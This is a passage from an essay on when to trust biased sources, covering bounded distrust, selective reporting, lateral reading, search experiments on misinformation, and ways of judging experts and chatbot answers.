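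Whether Fox will tell a falsehood depends on how people would react, not on how much damage it would do. Alexander assumes that Fox, like most outlets, helped to spread the story that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, which did more damage than one invented shooting would. When an outlet crosses some lines, its usual critics complain a bit more, but crossing others causes a giant scandal and may force it to close.

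Alexander's example for conservatives is a Washington Post article suggesting that Abraham Lincoln was friends with Karl Marx. The writer called it "nearly guaranteed" that Lincoln regularly read Marx, because Lincoln read a newspaper that published him. The article also mentioned that an American ambassador had told Marx's group that Lincoln appreciated them, but left out that this came in something like a form letter. Nearly every sentence was literally true, but an ordinary reader would end up believing something false. The Post also reported that the 2020 presidential election was fair. Alexander thinks a conservative who has caught the Post misleading readers about Marx can still believe it about the election. A few people wrote short rebuttals of the Marx article and then everyone forgot about it, whereas every major institution was examining the election.

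The rule behind both examples is to ask what a false statement of this kind would cost this source. Let *g* be what the source gains if people believe the falsehood, *d* the chance that someone exposes it, and *p* the penalty if that happens. Inventing the story pays only if

*g* > *d* × *p*

If the channel invented a shooting at the stadium, thousands of spectators and every rival's cameras would expose it within the hour, and the channel might not survive. For the Marx article, the chance of exposure, *d*, was also high, since critics did expose it, but the penalty, *p*, was close to nothing. A statement that is easy to check therefore isn't safe to believe unless the source will also be penalized for getting it wrong. When the podcast host recommends a tablet, *d* stays low for years, until someone runs a trial, and by then most of his audience will have forgotten what he said.

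The rule is about deliberate falsehoods. It covers honest mistakes only indirectly, because a source that would suffer serious consequences for an error has a reason to check first. Alexander mentions that reporters in a hurry have occasionally named the wrong suspect, and a listener should allow for that even when the channel is scrupulous.

In a reply called *On Bounded Distrust* (2022), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees about the shooting and gives six reasons for believing it. Fox would be making specific claims about physical events, everyone would soon know if they were false, and lying would do Fox a lot of harm for little gain. A mass shooting is also an awkward story for an outlet that opposes gun control, there is live footage, and Fox doesn't usually tell this sort of lie. Mowshowitz would still believe Fox without the footage. If CNN or MSNBC, which he thinks are keen to call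 any shooting a mass shooting, reported it without footage, he would put the chance that it was true at about 95%, and would double-check if his life depended on it. The 95% is only his guess, but lowering trust by degrees as reasons disappear seems more sensible than keeping a list of approved channels.

### Rules that nobody writes down

Mowshowitz disagrees with Alexander about how well anyone can know where the lines are. Alexander writes that "we all know where they are". Mowshowitz, who follows the news closely for a living, says that he doesn't, that the lines have moved in the past five years, and that they were different again thirty years ago. He thinks Alexander describes the rules of 1995, which one might still have believed in in 2015.

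Mowshowitz also has an explanation for why the penalty has fallen. Critics mostly punish an outlet for being unusually bad, so if its rivals repeat the same falsehood, *p* is small for all of them. His main evidence is the pandemic, when he believes officials and experts repeatedly made false statements that anyone could check. One of his examples is the early advice against masks. A reader pointed out that most of the wording fits Alexander's account better. In March 2020 the CDC, the American health agency, said it did not recommend masks for people who were well, which describes its recommendations and not whether masks work. Others thought a tweet by the Surgeon General had gone further. Nobody in this exchange counted how often officials made such false statements before and after 2015, so Mowshowitz's claim of a decline is an impression, though he may well be right.

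Even if the public standard of honesty never changed, the rules would change as people learned them. Alexander describes a government that predicts a good harvest five years in a row, and each year the harvest is bad. Savvy citizens learn to treat "good" as a warning and stock up on food. In the sixth year the government promises a glorious harvest, and they relax. Mowshowitz replies that once enough people have learned this code, the government can say "glorious" before a famine and fool the savvy. After that, "glorious" is also a warning, and citizens need a new code.

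He calls such a moment the "One Time", after a poker players' joke about the single lucky card they are owed. A source can sacrifice all its credibility for one falsehood if the stakes are high enough that *g* exceeds even a large *d* × *p*. A long record of never crossing a certain line is therefore weakest as evidence when the source has the most to gain by crossing it.

The two writers also reach the same conclusion about the 2020 election by different routes. Mowshowitz thinks that the Post's article on the election, like the one on Marx, arranged defensible statements for effect, and that nobody should have changed their mind because of it. He is very confident that the election was fair because a great many people badly wanted to find fraud, searched hard, and found almost nothing. Both arguments rely on scrutiny, but Mowshowitz's doesn't require trusting the Post, only recognizing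 that its opponents had every reason to publish what they found.

Alexander and Mowshowitz differ more over experts. Alexander thinks that academics sometimes obstruct research they dislike but seldom sign a plain falsehood, so he takes climatologists' joint statements as evidence that humans are warming the planet. Mowshowitz also believes that humans are warming the planet, but on other evidence. He says the joint statements add almost nothing, because scientists gain by signing and would suffer for dissenting, and so would be about as likely to sign if the claim were false.

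To support his side, Alexander cites a case in Sweden, where authorities brought misconduct charges against researchers who had reported that immigrants committed a disproportionate share of some crimes. He knows of no expert who then declared the opposite. Mowshowitz answers that a denial would have backfired because the official statistics were public. That is fair, but it also suggests that experts avoid false statements when outsiders have the data. Climatologists also make their temperature records public, and many people would love to catch them in a false statement.

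Alexander concedes at the end of his essay that working out the rules is a hard skill, that not everyone has it, and that for those who don't, universal distrust "might be a safer strategy than universal credulity". But someone who can't judge how much a lie would hurt an outlet has a third option, which is to check whether outlets with opposite loyalties report the same fact. This crude test fails when both sides benefit from the same falsehood, as when a small armed group and the government fighting it both want the group to look powerful. It would still work in the stadium and election examples. Universal distrust wouldn't, and Alexander warns that people who completely distrusted their only news source could end up unable to confirm basic facts.

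Zack M. Davis doubts that a difference in skill explains why some people trust a source and others don't. Davis's reply, *conflict theory of bounded distrust* (2023), borrows an example from Steven Pinker and two colleagues, in which a driver asks a police officer whether they can take care of the ticket on the spot. Honest and corrupt officers both recognise the offer of a bribe, but they respond differently because they want different things. The driver chose words that an honest officer couldn't use in court. Davis thinks political euphemisms work the same way. When a government raises taxes and calls it "revenue enhancement", its critics understand, but they don't get the plain public statement they need to rally people.

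A commenter objected that being able to decode a lie doesn't make anyone complicit in it, as the honest officer shows. That seems right, and it limits Davis's case against Alexander. But the practical point still holds. If a friend assures the listener that the host would never lie about *this*, the friend may be good at reading the host, or may own shares in the tablet company.

### Selected evidence

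Asking what a source would risk by making a false statement doesn't protect readers from misleading true ones. In a follow-up, *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media* (2022), Alexander argues that outlets of every sort mislead mainly by reporting true facts and leaving out others. Early in 2020, for example, respectable newspapers reported that flu had killed far more people than the coronavirus. This was true at the time because the virus had hardly begun to spread in the United States.

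Alexander says that even the conspiracy site Infowars based its claim that the Sandy Hook school shooting never happened on a real FBI report, which listed no murders in the town that year. The report listed none because it used local police figures, and state police had investigated the shooting. Alexander classifies this as a misleading use of true facts. That is too generous, because the claim itself was false even though the report was real. As his readers reminded him, the site's founder, Alex Jones, lost a $965 million defamation verdict for saying that the shooting was a hoax and the grieving parents were actors.

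In his more instructive example, the New York Times reported before the Iraq war that a defector said he had worked on secret weapons sites. The defector had said this, but later reporting suggested that he was lying, perhaps to get a visa. A reader who asked what the Times would risk by inventing an interview would rightly have concluded that the interview took place. She then had to ask what the defector would risk by lying.

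Leaving out facts about a tablet can mislead a listener as much as leaving out coin flips. Suppose ten known facts bear on whether the tablet works, five pointing each way. Each is independent of the others and twice as likely to turn up if the conclusion it points to is correct. A listener who starts at 50% and hears all ten stays at 50%, because five doublings of the odds cancel five halvings. But suppose the host mentions only the five favourable facts, all of them true. If she takes them at face value, she doubles the odds five times, to 32 to 1, and ends up 97% sure that the tablet works. If she knows that there are ten facts and that he always reports every favourable one and nothing else, she can infer that the other five are unfavourable, and she stays at 50%.

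| Favourable facts he reports, out of ten | Chance that the tablet works, taking them at face value | Chance, allowing for the selection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 6% |
| 5 | 97% | 50% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 98% |

In the top row, the three true facts count against the tablet, with the same odds as for the coin with three reported heads and seven missing tails. Mowshowitz reads the Marx article this way, reasoning that the writer would have included any better evidence than a shared newspaper and a form letter. A listener who dismissed the host would get the right answer in the middle row by luck, but would miss a strong warning in the top row and a strong recommendation in the bottom row.

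She does have to know how he selects his facts, because small differences in his method change what she should conclude. If he always stops at five favourable facts, however many more there are, then hearing five should raise her estimate to about 81%, since he would find that many 92% of the time if the tablet works and 21% of the time if it doesn't. If there are a hundred facts to choose from, he can always find five and she learns nothing. If he is a lazy partisan who reports the first three facts he comes across, the top row would badly mislead anyone who took him for a thorough one.

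### True headlines about vaccines

The study of Facebook links that CIDRAP reported is the best evidence of how much selected facts can matter. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published it in *Science* in 2024. They reasoned that a story does harm only if people see it and it changes their minds, so they estimated separately how many people saw each story and how much it influenced them. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the method. In randomised experiments, the researchers showed thousands of people the headlines of 130 vaccine stories and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. The more strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health, the more it reduced their intention to get vaccinated. The researchers then used readers' ratings and language software to predict the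 effect of 13,206 widely viewed links from the first three months of 2021, and combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

These links had 2.7 billion views in total. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 0.3% of those views, and all links from websites with low credibility ratings received 5.1%. Blocking all of those websites would have removed about one view in twenty.

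It would have let through the most viewed story, a Chicago Tribune article with 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. Its headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a vaccine, and that the CDC was investigating why. The article said that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably never click through to read it.

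The Tribune's headline about the doctor's death was true, and a reader could reasonably believe it because inventing a dead doctor would have seriously harmed the paper. But she might also have inferred that the vaccine probably killed him, which was false. Suppose ten million people receive a perfectly safe vaccine, and one healthy adult in 100,000 dies unexpectedly in any given fortnight. About a hundred of them will die within two weeks of the injection, and an editor needs only one for a story. Since the editor could find such a story whether or not the vaccine was dangerous, it should hardly affect the reader's opinion of the vaccine.

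The estimate that unflagged sceptical stories did 46 times as much to deter vaccination as flagged ones is a prediction from experiments that recorded intentions rather than vaccinations. People scrolling through Facebook also pay less attention than people taking a survey. These problems probably affect both sides of the comparison, though, and only an enormous error would close a 46-fold gap. Part of the gap may exist because flagging worked, as Facebook showed flagged links to fewer people. The figure that needs the most caution is Allen's "back-of-the-envelope" estimate, in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), that about 3 million more people might have been vaccinated without these stories.

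Allen gives another example from before the 2020 election. The most popular story on Facebook at the time reported that someone had found military ballots in the rubbish, most of them for Donald Trump. The story was true, but the headline didn't mention that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

### Well-informed and well-understood sources

A commenter on Davis's post compared reading a biased source to using baseball statistics. Minor-league statistics are misleading as they stand, but when properly adjusted, they predict how players will do in the major leagues. The economists Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, worked out when such adjustments make a biased source more useful than a better-informed one.

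In their model, everyone starts with a leaning, which Sethi and Yildiz call a perspective, and then receives some private information about the question at hand. The opinion a person states is a blend of the two. A listener wants the information, so she has to subtract the leaning, and she can do that only as well as she knows it. Let π be the precision of the source's information, so that a higher π means a better-informed source, and let *v* be the precision of her knowledge of its leaning. The noise in what she learns is

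1/π + 1/(π²*v*)

The first term is the source's own uncertainty, and the second is hers about the source. Suppose she can ask a specialist she has never heard before or a generalist she has followed for years:

| | π | *v* | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 4 | 0.1 | 0.25 + 0.625 = 0.875 |
| Generalist | 2 | 5 | 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 |

The generalist is the better choice, even though its information is only half as precise. Sethi and Yildiz give the example of a small poll from a firm whose errors always run in the same direction, which can be more useful than a large poll from a firm whose biases are unknown.

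The formula doesn't include how far the source leans. A fierce partisan is as useful as a neutral observer with the same information if the listener knows exactly how he leans, because she can correct for a large bias as easily as a small one. If that is right, bias alone is a poor reason to dismiss a source, and being unable to tell how the source is biased is a much better one. It also qualifies Mowshowitz's remark that Fox is either trustworthy in a given situation or not, whatever the viewer's politics. A Fox report may be equally accurate for everyone, but a regular viewer can learn more from it than someone who knows Fox only by reputation.

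Each time she hears a source, she also learns a little about its leaning, so *v* goes up. If her own information has a precision of 1, then by Sethi and Yildiz's formula, hearing the specialist once raises *v* from 0.1 to about 0.18, and hearing him twice raises it to about 0.27. By then his noise is down to 0.48 and he is the better source. But a listener who always picks the better source for today's question will keep choosing the generalist and never find out that the specialist can become the better source.

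The same thing happens on a larger scale in the full model, where people's expertise changes from one question to the next. If listeners start out knowing enough about one another's leanings, everyone ends up consulting whoever is best informed. Otherwise, each person settles on a few familiar experts and permanently stops listening to the rest, including some who know more. People also tend to consult experts from their own field on questions outside it. A population can split into groups that listen only to their own members, even when everyone starts in the same position. Sethi and Yildiz say that most of these results also hold when people plan ahead.

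In the model, nobody lies or picks which facts to mention, so it describes an honest reviewer with peculiar tastes better than it describes the podcast host. Each person's leaning also stays fixed, so what a listener has learned about it never goes out of date, whereas the host's leaning could change with his next sponsor.

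## Investigating the source or searching for the claim

A biased source is more useful to someone who knows how it leans, but finding that out takes time, and the podcast listener may have only a few minutes. She could search for the host's name and see who pays him, or she could search for the tablet and see what other people say about it. In experiments, these two kinds of search have had quite different effects.

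### How fact-checkers read a page

The idea of lateral reading, or leaving a page to look into its source, comes from observing professionals. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), the education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew observed ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they judged live websites. One task was to compare the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small conservative group with a similar name. Every fact-checker thought the Academy was more reliable, but only half of the historians and a fifth of the students did.

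The historians and students mostly stayed on the page and read it from top to bottom. They paid attention to its logo and web address, which the page's owners choose. The fact-checkers took a quick look and left. Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, give the two questions that lateral readers ask: who is behind the information, and what do other sources say? In practice the method goes roughly like this:

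1. Before reading the page closely, open a new tab and search for the name of whoever published it.
2. Look down the whole list of results before clicking on any of them, which teachers of the method call "click restraint".
3. Read what independent pages say about who runs the organisation and who pays for it.
4. Go back to the original page only if it still seems worth the time, then see what other sources say about its claim.

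The listener might discover at the third step that the tablet's manufacturer owns part of the podcast. That would give her a reason to doubt everything the host says about the company's products, but she still wouldn't know whether the tablet works. Wineburg and McGrew tested how well people judged websites, and someone who does that well can still be wrong about a particular statement on one. Their groups were also small, and the fact-checkers were professionals.

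### Whether the lessons last

Teenagers can learn the method. In *Lateral reading on the open Internet* (2022), Wineburg and four colleagues reported a trial in American high school government classes. The 271 students whose teachers gave them six 50-minute lessons improved more at judging websites than 228 students in ordinary classes. A shorter Swedish workshop raised scores by 0.65 standard deviations, a large gain for a single lesson. Usually, more than half of its participants start using a search engine or a similar tool to check posts.

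The Swedish researchers had measured those gains within days. In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, Nygren and Efimova (2025) followed 459 students at one school and tested them again about three months later. Of the students, 182 had spent about half an hour in the workshop, 79 had no lesson, and 198 had played *Bad News*, a game that teaches players the tricks of misinformation by having them spread it. Neither lesson had a significant lasting effect. In the workshop group, 13% said they had used a digital tool to check the test posts, compared with 12% before the workshop. The figure for the group with no lesson was 15%.

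The workshop group's ratings of a true post that was difficult to check improved by 0.31 standard deviations more than those of the group with no lesson, but the margin of error was about as large, so the trial can't distinguish a useful lasting gain from none. It found no gain on a false post. The school also didn't assign classes entirely at random. The figures for tool use are clearer, and they suggest that the habit of checking had faded, even if the students still knew how to check. Half an hour may be too little. Nygren and Efimova recommend repeated practice, which they did not test.

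They also found that students who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking were more sceptical of both true and false news. The researchers suspect that the short questionnaire measured general distrust. Either way, a lesson that only made students more suspicious would improve their scores on false stories and worsen them on true ones.

### Five experiments on searching for a story

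Many media literacy campaigns give the simpler advice to search online for a story that looks doubtful. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, using popular articles from mainstream and disreputable sites, usually within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers rated each article, and the researchers treated the most common rating as correct. They compared how often people, with and without searching online, rated false or misleading articles as true.

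| Study | Design | Rise in the share rating a false story true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,006 people, some of whom the researchers encouraged to search | 5.7 percentage points |
| 2 | The same people judged a story before and after searching | 7.1 points |
| 3 | As in study 2, with the same stories months later | 6.6 points |
| 4 | As in study 2, with COVID-19 stories in June 2020 | 6.7 points |
| 5 | Separate groups, with searching required and recorded | 10.7 points |

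In the first study, the relative increase was 19%, from roughly 30% of judgments to 36%. In the second study, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated a story false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false.

Aslett and colleagues think the cause is a data void, a topic on which a search engine can find little except unreliable pages. Disreputable sites copy one another's stories and use phrases that nobody else uses, and fact-checkers may not get to a story for weeks, if at all. In the fifth study, a browser extension recorded what people saw. When they searched about a false story, 38% saw at least one unreliable site in the top ten results, compared with 15% when they searched about a true one. Searching raised belief in false stories among people whose results were in the lower half for quality, but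 had no detectable effect among the rest.

Copies can mislead because search results look the same whether or not the sites checked a story independently. Suppose a reader thinks a story is 30% likely to be true and finds three more sites that report it. If each site had checked the story independently and had a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds would double three times and she should think the story 77% likely. If the sites publish whatever the first one publishes, each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and she should stay at 30%.

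The quality of the results depended a lot on what people typed. About 9% of the searches were the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of the others. According to one false story, America faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included "engineered", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" without that word did.

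### Criticism and further tests

The evidence on search quality is weaker than the evidence that searching raised belief. The researchers randomly assigned people to search, but they could not assign the results, so people who got poor results may have differed in other ways. The fact-checkers also disagreed fairly often. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they re-analysed. The data come from 2019 to 2021, and search engines have changed since.

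Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, reanalyzed 765 searches about false stories from the fifth study and argued that how people search matters more than whether they do. People who rejected the story had searched slightly more often, 1.8 times on average compared with 1.5. Their searches shared fewer words with the headline and returned somewhat better sites. This fits Aslett and colleagues' explanation but has the same weakness, since careful people may both word their searches better and judge stories better.

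Elsweiler and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 200 Americans searched for information about a new misleading article. Some saw a tip on how to search. The tips made no significant difference to the quality of the results. Of the people told to read all the search results before wording a query, 78% recognised the article as false, compared with 60% of those who saw no tip. With roughly forty people in each group, the gap may be due to chance, and the researchers didn't test it for significance. But the tip resembles click restraint, and in a separate simulation the more reputable sites tended to appear lower on the first page of results. Everyone in the experiment searched, so it can't show whether searching helps.

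Other researchers have found that searching helps. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after looking for information online than they had before. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) cites work by Tu (2024) in which people who looked up related information judged headlines more accurately than people who did not. Timing may explain some of the difference. Someone who searches for an old claim that scientists have already answered in public will probably find those answers, while someone who searches for yesterday's story may find only the sites that spread it. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Aslett and colleagues found nearly the same effect months after publication, and some false stories are never publicly corrected.

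Neither group of researchers has shown that lateral reading fails. Aslett and colleagues gave people little guidance on how to search, and named lateral reading among the methods that deserve testing. For the podcast listener, the results suggest searching for the host or the manufacturer first. If she searches for the claim, she should use her own words, such as "do minerals shorten colds", and leave out any name the host has given his theory.

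### True stories from poor outlets

Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories. It raised belief in true stories from disreputable outlets by 10.5 points in the first study, almost twice the rise for false stories, and by 23 points in the fifth. The effect was smaller or absent for true stories from mainstream outlets, perhaps because 65% to 80% of people believed them without searching.

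Whether searching helped overall depends on how many of the disreputable outlets' stories were true. Participants in the first study judged true stories from these outlets 2,782 times, and false stories from all outlets 2,275 times. So even if every false story came from a disreputable outlet, at least 55% of the judgments of these outlets' stories were of true ones, leaving aside stories on which the fact-checkers reached no verdict. Out of 100 such judgments, searching would lead people to accept about six more true stories and between two and three more false ones. On those figures, searching is worthwhile for these outlets' stories unless believing a false story is more than about twice as bad as missing a true one, as it may well be for a story about vaccines.

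A reader who dismissed the outlets would have believed none of the false stories, but she would also have given no weight to the 55 true ones unless she came across them elsewhere. The experiments used each outlet's most popular articles, so the proportions may differ among its other articles.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Looking up the tablet may leave the listener with a pharmacologist who recommends it and a doctor who says it is useless. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two experts:

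- the arguments they give, including how well each answers the other;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, as shown by qualifications, for example;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

The obvious objection is that a novice who could use this evidence wouldn't be a novice, since most of the doctor's premises will be technical, and so will most of what she has been right about in the past. Goldman answers that anyone can assess some of the evidence. The listener can notice that the doctor replies to every objection while the pharmacologist keeps changing the subject. The listener can also check some predictions without understanding how the expert made them. For example, she may not be able to follow an astronomer's calculation of the next solar eclipse, but she can go outside on the day and see whether it happens.

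Goldman also warned about relying on the number of people who agree with a claim. If a guru's followers repeat whatever he says, their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are, because they would agree whether or not he was right. Real followers are seldom that passive. If each would repeat 90% of the guru's true claims and 80% of his false ones, each follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, and ten who decide separately multiply the odds that a claim is true by about 3.2. Two experts who had studied the question independently, each with a ratio of 2, would multiply the odds by 4.

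### When the signs are fake

In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), Neil Levy argues that Goldman and others who have proposed similar lists are too optimistic. Most people know the signs of expertise, but those who want to deceive them know the signs too and can imitate them. Levy calls the result "epistemic pollution". Climate change deniers set up the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change, whose reports have the same format and section headings as those of the real Intergovernmental Panel. Drug companies worked with the academic publisher Elsevier to produce advertising that looked like peer-reviewed journals. Even after people discover such fakes, the fakes give everyone a reason to doubt genuine journals.

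Levy also considers the other signs. A practised debater can raise far more points than a scientist has time to answer, and the audience may think the debater has won. Accusations of bias don't settle much either, since vaccine opponents point to drug companies' money and climate change deniers point to research grants. Track records are hard for a novice to use because experts seldom make predictions as easy to check as one by the columnist Charles Krauthammer. When American forces had failed to find banned weapons in Iraq after five weeks, he wrote that there would be a credibility problem if they had found none after five months, and they found none.

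Agreement among experts can mislead too. If universities refused doctorates to everyone who disagreed with the accepted view, all the qualified experts would hold it, even if it was wrong. Levy trusts a consensus when researchers from all the relevant disciplines have tested it over a long time, as with climate change. In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, he thought there was no such consensus yet about how governments should respond.

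He concludes that people with accurate beliefs about science are mostly lucky. Their families and schools taught them which institutions to trust, and what feels like independent judgment is usually skilful deference. He therefore wants societies to make signs of trustworthiness more reliable, for example by making it harder for non-experts to look like experts.

Levy is right that signs of expertise are unreliable, but they can still be useful. If 90% of real experts and 45% of impostors can show an impressive qualification, the qualification doubles the odds that its owner is an expert. Combining several signs helps less than one might hope, because an impostor with enough money can fake them all. Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers easily saw through the name of the American College of Pediatricians, which Levy uses as an example of pollution. He could reply that they succeeded because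 they already knew which pages about the College to believe. That seems partly true, and it is a good reason to teach students which reference works and news organisations are dependable, as well as how to look up a source in a new tab.

### Judging credibility and not evidence

Allchin (2021), in *Who Speaks for Science?*, goes further, arguing that people who aren't experts should set the evidence aside and ask who is credible. People who reject mainstream science usually do trust science, he says, but they listen to the wrong people. For example, protesters who blamed 5G phone masts for COVID-19 carried placards reading "Have you heard of SCIENCE?", and the Flat Earth Society tells visitors to rely on their own senses and offers them dozens of experiments.

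According to Allchin, anyone who invites the public to weigh the evidence can choose which evidence the public sees. The case for human-caused climate change involves too many sciences for one person to check, and even climate scientists rely on one another. He wants people to ask first whether a speaker is honest, then whether the speaker has the relevant expertise and is reporting what experts agree on.

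He describes five tactics that "science con artists" use to gain trust:

- looking and sounding the part, with a friendly manner or a lab coat;
- disguise, such as enlisting a scientist from the wrong field;
- appeals to group loyalty, as when South Africa's health minister rejected AIDS drugs as foreign;
- manufactured doubt, including endless calls for more research;
- repetition across so many outlets that a claim begins to sound familiar.

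Allchin hopes that students who learn these tactics in advance will resist them, and cites studies that support this. But in the Swedish trial, the game that teaches such tactics had no measurable effect after three months.

Allchin's advice works well for climate change but has drawbacks elsewhere. He admits that a well-educated reader could see that maps seem to link phone masts to infections only because both are more common where more people live. Such a reader does not need to look up who drew the maps. And someone who always set the evidence aside would have thrown away the letter from Ramanujan, who had no credentials. Allchin's rule makes more sense for large, technical subjects on which experts have had time to agree.

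### How well people read the signs

People don't always notice when a source has something to gain. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a little over 100 people each. Participants read short news items in which a scientist made a claim and a critic called it debatable. They trusted the scientist more when the critic worked in another field. But except for the psychology students, they largely ignored whether the critic had something to gain, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills. The articles mentioned this only in passing, as real news often does. A listener could easily miss a guest's employer if it comes up only once, at the start of an episode.

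Groups of people do better at judging news outlets. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites, which were mainstream, highly partisan or known for fabricating stories. When the researchers gave Democrats' and Republicans' ratings equal weight, the averages correlated at 0.90 with professional fact-checkers' ratings. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them more than the sites known for fabricating stories.

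This result is better than Levy's argument would suggest, though it is easier to tell a national newspaper from a site that invents stories than to rank two ordinary newspapers. The result also concerns averages, and an individual's ratings can be much worse than the crowd's. Much of the crowd's accuracy came from distrust of unfamiliar sites, since the averages became far less accurate when Pennycook and Rand dropped ratings from people who didn't know a site. Unfamiliarity is therefore useful evidence about a news site, but it will also count against a good outlet that is new or serves a small community.

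Other signs mislead because of prejudice. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker uses "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. One of her examples is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. He tells the truth, and the evidence supports him, but the white jury won't believe him.

The hearer uses the wrong likelihood ratio. Suppose a nurse's word on a subject deserves a ratio of 4, but a patient treats it as 1.5 because of the nurse's accent. If the patient initially thinks a claim is 20% likely, hearing it from the nurse will raise that to 27%, when it should have risen to 50%. People who are often underrated like this may also stop speaking up, and then nobody learns how accurate they were.

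Fricker asks hearers to notice when prejudice might be affecting them and to raise their estimate of the speaker's credibility to compensate. When they can't tell by how much, they can suspend judgment or look for more evidence. Noticing prejudice is hard because people are often unaware of their own. Looking at qualifications can help, because a nursing registration, for example, is evidence that doesn't depend on a speaker's accent. But it can also preserve old prejudices if the institutions that award the qualifications have kept people out.

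### Checking what a chatbot says

Dabran-Zivan and colleagues studied how 30 adults aged 18 to 39 checked answers from Google and from Bing-Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that listed its sources. In one task, a friend short of money asks whether to buy an expensive juice detox kit. Participants gave their advice first, then searched with one tool and then the other.

When using Google, all 30 participants consulted at least three sources, and 23 went to official ones such as the health ministry. Although 26 said that an author's expertise mattered, only one looked for information about an author. When using the chatbot, half clicked on the links it gave, but only to check whether it had summarised the pages correctly. An accurate summary of a bad page would pass that check. Twelve judged the chatbot by the names of the sites it cited, usually without assessing the sites themselves. Twelve also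 assumed that a machine would be more objective than a person.

So for the podcast listener, a chatbot's list of sources is only a starting point for lateral reading. She would still need to find out who runs the sites on the list, and whether other good sites disagree with them.

The participants' wording caused trouble with both tools because, like the people who searched for "engineered famine", they put part of the answer into their questions. One man who already believed that people should use only reusable cutlery searched Google for the disadvantages of bamboo utensils and later asked the chatbot almost the same question. With both tools, sixteen of the 30 participants looked for or favoured information that supported their existing beliefs.

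Observing thirty people can show that these habits exist but not how common they are. Most of the participants were also new to chatbots, which have improved a great deal since the sessions in the summer of 2023. The habit of accepting a summary may have spread in the meantime. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center study of 900 Americans' browsing, which found that people clicked on fewer links when Google showed an AI-written summary above its results.

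A chatbot will also answer questions about its sources. A user can ask what expertise the authors have, whether scientists agree, or what the best evidence on the other side is. The answers could point to pages that the original question didn't turn up, but they may be wrong, so the user would have to check them elsewhere. In an introductory session, the researchers had shown participants how to ask such questions, but none did so during the tasks.

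## Refusing to listen in advance

Someone who looks up a claim can still be persuaded by what she finds, but people also settle some questions before they look. The podcast listener might decide that nothing the host says about remedies will change her mind, or that no argument for the tablet will, whoever makes it. This goes further than skipping an episode to save forty minutes, because she would ignore the evidence even if hearing it took no time. Some philosophers think that people are sometimes entitled to do this. But if she is wrong, she may have decided to ignore whatever would have corrected her.

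### The dogmatism puzzle

A librarian knows that Tom stole a book, because she saw him slip it into his bag. If he stole it, any evidence that he didn't is misleading. She can work this out, and nobody should be swayed by evidence they know to be misleading. So it seems that she may ignore anything anyone says in Tom's defence. By the same reasoning, people could stop listening on any subject they know something about.

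This puzzle about Tom appears in a 1973 book by the philosopher Gilbert Harman, and philosophers usually credit the idea to Saul Kripke. Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge, in a passage Jeremy Fantl quotes in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. The librarian now knows that Tom is guilty. Once she hears a good alibi, she may no longer know it, and then she has no grounds for calling the alibi misleading.

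Suppose she is 98% sure that Tom is guilty (odds of 49 to 1), allowing for the chance that she mistook someone else for him. A colleague then says that Tom was in another room all afternoon, which the colleague would be ten times as likely to say if Tom were innocent. Her odds fall to 4.9 to 1, or 83%. If a second colleague independently says the same, her confidence should fall to 33%. The puzzle depends on treating 98% as certainty. Even if she is 98% sure that Tom is guilty, she should be less sure that an alibi would be false if one turned up, because alibis turn up more often for innocent people.

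Harman's answer applies only to evidence she has already received. If she walks out before her colleague can speak, she never gets the evidence, and on Harman's account she keeps her knowledge. Her reason to stay is the one behind Good's theorem. Hearing the colleague takes almost no effort, and she has a one in fifty chance of accusing the wrong person.

### Knowing that an argument fails without finding the flaw

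Fantl defends a kind of refusal that is compatible with Harman's answer. He begins with a 2016 lecture in which the philosopher Richard Swinburne argued that homosexual acts are wrong. Swinburne's defenders complained that his critics never engaged with his arguments. Fantl thinks people often have no duty to engage. They may be busy or unqualified, but they can also know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong.

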